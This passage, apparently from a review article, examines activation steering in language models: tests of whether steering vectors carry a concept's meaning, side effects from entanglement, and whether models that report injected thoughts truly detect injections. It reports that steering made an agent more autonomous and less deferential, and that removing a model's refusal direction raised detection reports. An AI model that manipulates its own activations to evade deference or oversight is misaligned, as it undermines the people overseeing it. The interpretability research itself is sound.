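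A stronger test keeps the question and swaps the meanings of the labels. Shih and colleagues did this with the vectors they had built to restore correct answers on word tasks such as translation. They assigned the correct answer to label 0 in one version of each prompt and to label 1 in the other. If g₀ and g₁ are the changes that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus that of label 1, then

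S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the effect that follows the meaning, and T is the part that stays with the literal label. The table compares their results with three idealised cases.

| | g₀ (label 0 correct) | g₁ (label 1 correct) | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries "correct answer" | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes towards label 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flattens a correct preference | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
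| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.41 | −0.78 | −0.32 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.03 | 0.48 | −0.25 | 0.23 |

Steering pushed Qwen towards label 1 whichever label was correct. In both models, the part of the effect that followed the meaning was negative, so it worked against the correct answer. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't carry an abstract "correct answer" signal.

Flattening could explain the negative S, because the unsteered models usually chose the correct label (93% of the time in Qwen and 70% in Llama). It would also explain why S became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only questions the models had answered correctly under both assignments. Repeating the test with random vectors would help check this explanation.

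Other vectors follow the intended meaning more closely. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a direction from activations recorded while models judged whether an answer was correct, replying "Yes" or "No". Adding it favoured "Yes" by 2.39 logits per unit of strength. When the replies were "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, it favoured the reply meaning "correct" by 1.30, and with the letters swapped, by 0.46. Random directions had essentially no effect. The same formulas give S = 0.88 and T = 0.42, so about two thirds of the 1.30 shift followed the meaning and the rest was a push towards "A". Jang and colleagues didn't report steering with "No" meaning correct, so part of the 2.39 could be a push towards the word "Yes".

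A still more demanding test is to change what the model must do with the concept. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited one hidden part of the state in the model's activations, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the edit really changes the state, its effect on the next state should depend on the next move. In two versions of the task, the model's prediction matched the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When they changed the move, the prediction changed accordingly, which a push towards a fixed answer couldn't achieve. But few steering studies can copy this test, because concepts such as flattery have no exact rules for what should happen next.

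### Legitimate spillover, entanglement and disruption

Steering may legitimately change some behaviours beyond the intended concept, because concepts are related. For example, a less sycophantic model should disagree with mistaken users more often, and counting this as a side effect would penalise successful steering. Researchers can reasonably defend such changes if they say beforehand which behaviours should change and in which direction, because after seeing the results they could find a connection between almost any two behaviours.

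Illegitimate side effects have at least two possible causes, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes. Steering can push activations outside their normal range, or the steering direction can overlap with the directions of other features, which is called entanglement. If two concepts' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activation one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. Both problems grow with steering strength.

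*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives a likely example of entanglement. It tested five vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference. All of them mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence vector, for example, had a standardised effect of 0.52 on persistence and 1.29 on autonomy. But the vectors also changed tool use in distinct ways that generic disruption would be unlikely to produce. With the autonomy vector, code execution rose from 0% to 48% of the model's tool calls, while with the tool-use vector, 88% of its calls were web searches.

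Three comparisons could help to separate the causes. At moderate strengths, they should give roughly these results:

| Cause of the side effect | Unrelated directions with equal KL | Same vector, sign reversed | Other methods for the same concept, including prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic disruption | Similar side effect | Same direction | Little or none with prompting |
| Entanglement in one vector | Little or none | Opposite direction | Differs between methods |
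| Link between the concepts | Little or none | Opposite direction | Similar side effect |

Prompting can show that a link isn't specific to one vector, but not whether the link is legitimate, since the model may have learned a misleading association in training.

Some of the side effects Siu and colleagues found seem specific to the vector or the model. When they steered Llama against unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while CAA increased them. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts were 28% to the left and 25% to the right in the full paper, but 19% and 21% in the conference abstract of *SteeringSafety*. With either set of figures, a simple link between hallucination and political views wouldn't explain the opposite shifts.

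*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steers a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, by changing the path that tokens take. For each concept's path, it measures how much the probabilities of that concept's words and of other concepts' words change relative to a random path. Steering toward the two concepts with the strongest effects raised the probability of their own words more than that of other concepts' words, while weaker concepts were less specific. An effect that every path produced equally would cancel out in this comparison, so any remaining effect on other concepts' words is more likely to come from entanglement between concepts than from generic disruption. The study measures only words, so it can't distinguish steering a concept from steering a preference for its vocabulary.

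## When a model reports an injected concept, has it noticed or been pushed towards "yes"?

Some researchers steer a model and then ask it whether it has noticed. A "yes" could mean that the model detected the change to its activations, or that steering simply disrupted its yes/no answer. In several larger models, control experiments are evidence against a uniform push towards "yes", but they don't rule out that anything unusual makes the model less likely to give its default "no".

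### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the best-known version of this experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "oceans", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about oceans." and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey began adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply.

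A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought.

Naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection, because the vector is still raising the probability of the concept's words while the model replies. The "yes" still needs explaining, and Lindsey considers two explanations that don't require noticing. The vectors might push the model towards "yes" on any question, or they might make it less confident in its default "no" (the flattening described earlier).

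To test both possibilities, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". At strength 2, which the detection trials also used, "yes" answers didn't become more common. At strength 4, reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. This second result counts against a simple push towards "yes", because reversing the vector should reverse the push, but it doesn't count against flattening.

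### Easy questions can hide a shift

Lindsey counted answers, and *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a count can miss a large change in the logits. Suppose injection raises the "yes" logit by 4 relative to the "no" logit on every question. A detection question where "yes" starts 4 below "no" goes from 2% "yes" to 50%. The control question "Is the Earth flat?", where "yes" starts 12 below "no", goes from 0.0006% to 0.03%, so it seems unaffected when only answers are counted.

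Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used control questions of varying difficulty and measured probabilities instead of counting answers. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection, so any effect had to come through the stored results of processing the earlier text. Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might introspect, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document.

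Either a push of 4.4 logits or flattening that shrank the logit gap to 8.5% of its original size would produce the larger rise. The table shows how each would shift the answers to other questions, using assumed starting probabilities, alongside the largest shifts Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured. All shifts are in percentage points.

| Control question | Assumed "yes" without injection | Shift from a 4.4-logit push | Shift from flattening | Largest measured shift |
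|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answer "no" | 0.001% | +0.08 | +27 | under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 50% | +49 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Easy, answer "yes" | 99.999% | 0 | −27 | under 0.2 |

Neither explanation fits all three rows. A uniform push towards "yes" should have shown up on the ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and uniform flattening should have shown up on the easy ones.

The confusing questions, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong. Injection shifted the model's answers to them by up to 25.8 points, compared with at most 39.1 for the introspection question, and under several prompts these answers shifted more than the answer to the introspection question did. Injection may therefore have a generic effect that mainly changes answers the model is unsure about. However, there were only four confusing questions, and Pearson-Vogel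 and colleagues didn't match them to the introspection question's starting probability. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect, but it may also have disrupted the model less.

Flattening can raise the probability of "yes" to even odds but no further. With one vaguer prompt, the average of the accuracies on injected and uninjected trials was 84%, so the model must have favoured "yes" on at least 68% of injected trials, which flattening alone can't explain. But this prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The injection itself makes a concept salient, so a model could answer correctly without detecting that anyone had intervened.

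### Absurd questions in the same setting

Steering could also push a model towards "yes" only on questions that resemble the experiment. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Without steering, neither model claimed to detect a thought. With steering, Qwen claimed to detect one in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer.

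There was little sign that steering pushed Qwen towards "yes" in general. Qwen normally answered "no" to 18 of the 20 plain questions, and 17 of those stayed below 3% "yes" under steering. The exception, which asked whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, reached 22.7%. When Qwen named the wrong injected concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. In the logits at intermediate layers, steering mostly favoured "no" on the plain questions.

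Qwen's answers to the other two plain questions look more like flattening. It answered "yes" to both without steering, and under steering the share of "yes" answers fell to 54.0% and 51.5%. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without steering, so Qwen's odds of answering "yes" may already have been close to even.

They then kept the same setup but changed the question. Qwen was told that on half of the trials Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind, and was asked whether this was happening. It never said "yes" without steering, but said "yes" in 12–16% of coherent replies when steered at the most affected layer. In a similar test, it claimed 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel.

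Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is real at these layers because the detection question drew more "yes" answers than any of the false claims. That comparison depends on each question's logit gap before steering. If the absurd question's gap started about 1.8 lower than the detection question's, the same push would produce roughly 16% "yes" answers on the absurd question and 54% on the detection question, even though both rates would look like 0% without steering.

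Lederman and Mahowald also chose which layers to focus on using a control that later proved ambiguous. At many layers, steered models were just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves, so the two researchers concentrated on layers where "yes" answers about another model were rare. They later found that a long prompt about the model itself also produced few "yes" answers at those layers. The original gap between the two questions may therefore have come from prompt length, and they withdrew their earlier interpretation of it.

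### Removing the default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside Gemma3-27B for what makes it answer "yes". For pairs of concepts that the model often detected, they injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

The reported mechanism is closer to the second rival account. Some features, called gates, promote the default "no", and injected vectors activate various earlier features that suppress the gates. This could be how the model detects an injection, or how a disturbance weakens a default answer. The two explanations lead to different predictions only if the gates also control unrelated "no" answers.

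Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In the altered model, injection therefore raised the rate of reported detections from 7.3% to 63.8%. Flattening the odds between "yes" and "no" can't explain this increase alone, because it would raise the rate to 50% at most.

### What a correlation of 0.999 can show

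Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, draw opposite conclusions from the same pair of numbers. In the main text, they compare how far injection shifts Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" on the detection question and on factual questions whose answer is "no". Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and their difference averaged −0.006 ± 0.033 logits. They conclude that injection pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question.

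An appendix gives the same figures for a control question about whether 1 + 1 = 3, with different layers and strengths. There, the average shift on the control question itself is −0.006 ± 0.033, and the paper concludes that the model's "yes" reflects genuine sensitivity to the injection.

The correlation can't show which of these conclusions is right, because it would be 1 whether the two shifts were always equal or the detection shift was always ten times the other. A control average near zero can't show this either, because positive and negative shifts can cancel, as they do in *Detecting the Disturbance*, the earlier paper in which Hahami and colleagues tested the same model over what appear to be the same 40 combinations.

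| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the detection question | 1.65 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.41 | 0.01 |
| Shift on the control questions | 1.66 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

The control shift averages almost zero, although it reaches 1.66 at layer 0. The match between the two rows at every layer matters more than this average, because it suggests a shared cause. The appendix probably mislabels the numbers, because a spread of 0.033 fits the differences between the rows but is far too small for control shifts that range from −0.41 to 1.66.

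This result may not apply to larger models. In the 14 open models that *Introspection or entropy?* tested, the detection shift exceeded the control shift by only 0.013 logits on average, but the difference ranged from −2.83 to +4.14 across individual models.

### Injected, or just unusual?

Even a model that passes these controls might be detecting something broader than an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both detected real injections more often than chance, but they also often reported injected thoughts on these trials.

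That mistake is understandable if the only choices are an injected thought or nothing. But when Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't tell it apart from injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they misdescribed the injection to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, then asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the document on introspection, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when they described the injection correctly. Whether the model answers "yes" seems to depend on whether something has changed, and hardly on how the question describes the change.

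### Questions that separate the accounts

The three accounts make different predictions for different types of question.

| Question | General push towards "yes" | Flattening | Detecting the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with a very confident "no" | Shift visible only in the logits | Towards even odds | Little or no shift |
| Unrelated, but matched to the detection question | Same shift as on the detection question | Same shift as on the detection question | Much smaller shift |
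| "Was this a control trial?", normally "yes" | More "yes" | Towards even odds, but not past them | Towards "no", possibly past even odds |
| Which of ten sentences received the injection? | 10% correct | 10% correct | More than 10% correct |

For a matched control, researchers would measure the unsteered logit gap on many unrelated questions and keep those close to the detection question's gap. They should also match the wording, since Qwen's answers about the cow show that the setting itself makes "yes" more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* provides a useful approximation of such a control by plotting each question's shift against its unsteered gap. The study also asked models whether the trial was a control. Injection moved one model strongly towards "yes", the wrong answer, and another towards "no".

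Forced choices avoid the problem because "yes" isn't one of the options. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and had the model complete a reply that already said it had detected a thought, leaving only the sentence number to fill in. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 88% of the time. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both results came from early layers, and accuracy fell to about chance at later ones. So the model carried usable information about where the injection was, even though its "yes" answers showed nothing beyond a general shift.

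Fine-tuning can improve this ability. Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to locate injections, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. They report that the skill transferred to comparing injection strengths, but the best average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, about chance level.

Forced-choice questions can also test whether a model can identify what was injected. *Introspection or entropy?* asked 14 models whether they detected a thought about, for example, "oceans" after injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. A general push or flattening should affect both cases equally, and no model showed a significant difference. By contrast, after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injected vector, their model could often pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list. It was right 99.9% of the time for "programming"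 but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the concept still influences the model, not that the model recognises it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

The same objection applies to tests that ask the model which sentence received the injection. In a five-sentence version, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 and found that every attention head in the next layer shifted its attention most towards the injected sentence. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text.) The extra attention might make the model more likely to answer any question about the list with that sentence's number. Asking which sentence is the longest, with the same injection, would test this. If the model still tends to choose the injected sentence, its success at locating injections is weak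 evidence that it has noticed one.
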